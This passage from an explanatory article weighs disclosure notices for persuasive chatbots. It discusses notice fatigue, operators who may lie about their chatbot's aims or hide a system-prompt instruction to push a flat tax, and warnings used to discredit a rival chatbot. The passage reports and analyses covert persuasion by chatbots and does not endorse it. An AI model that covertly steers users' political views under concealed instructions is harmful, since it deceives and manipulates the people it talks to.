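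Finally, the notices may differ less in their effects than they appear to. In the book experiment, the label and warning may have removed up to 44% of the chatbot's effect, and the range for Orchinik and Rand's warnings starts at 37%, so the two ranges overlap. The writing study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Notices that people stop seeing

Each of these experiments showed people a notice once, before a short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of disclosing intent could weaken as people get used to it. Even in their experiment, about one person in five didn't correctly remember the disclosure a few minutes later, despite the ten-second wait and the constant banner. Using the same method for both figures, they estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among the people it reached and by 6.7 points among everyone assigned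 to see it. Someone who opens a chatbot at home to plan dinner will probably be less attentive than a paid participant.

The European Commission acknowledges this problem in its guidelines, calling it "banner blindness". It advises companies to match notices to the situation and considers one prominent notice enough in most cases. It recommends reminders for riskier uses, such as financial or health advice and AI companions, but its examples don't include political persuasion.

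A general warning is likely to wear off faster than an intent disclosure. The same warning would have to appear on every chatbot, including the many that aren't steering anyone, so users would soon realize they can't learn anything from it about the one they are using. An intent disclosure appears only where there is an intention to disclose, and its content varies by chatbot. No published experiment has tested either kind over weeks of ordinary use, although the platform Velez and colleagues built for their eight-week study would be well suited to doing so.

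### Operators with something to hide

Operators can lie when they disclose their intent, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Their results show why operators would be tempted to cheat. People who saw the disclosure changed their minds less, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalties for it. A campaign that discloses its aim therefore loses both influence and public approval, and a competitor that says nothing avoids those losses unless someone catches it.

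An operator could also comply without revealing what its chatbot is instructed to do. A campaign could say its chatbot "helps voters understand tax reform", which might be true but would hide the instruction to argue for a flat tax. Quoting the system prompt makes it harder to hide such instructions.

Honest disclosures could help dishonest operators. If people got used to seeing a notice on every chatbot with an agenda, they might assume a chatbot without one is neutral. Levine's truth-default theory suggests the same, since a missing notice gives people no reason to become suspicious. Nobody has tested this with chatbots, but researchers could easily do so by showing one group several chatbots with intent disclosures, then a persuasive one without, and comparing its effect on that group with its effect on people who had never seen a disclosure.

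People can also use warnings to discredit someone else's chatbot. To avoid deceiving anyone, DiGiuseppe and Robison used only authentic photographs and true statements about Altman. By choosing different ones for each party, they led both Democrats and Republicans to see the same chatbot as biased against them. The warnings were themselves one-sided, and a politician who disliked a chatbot's accurate answers could use the same method.
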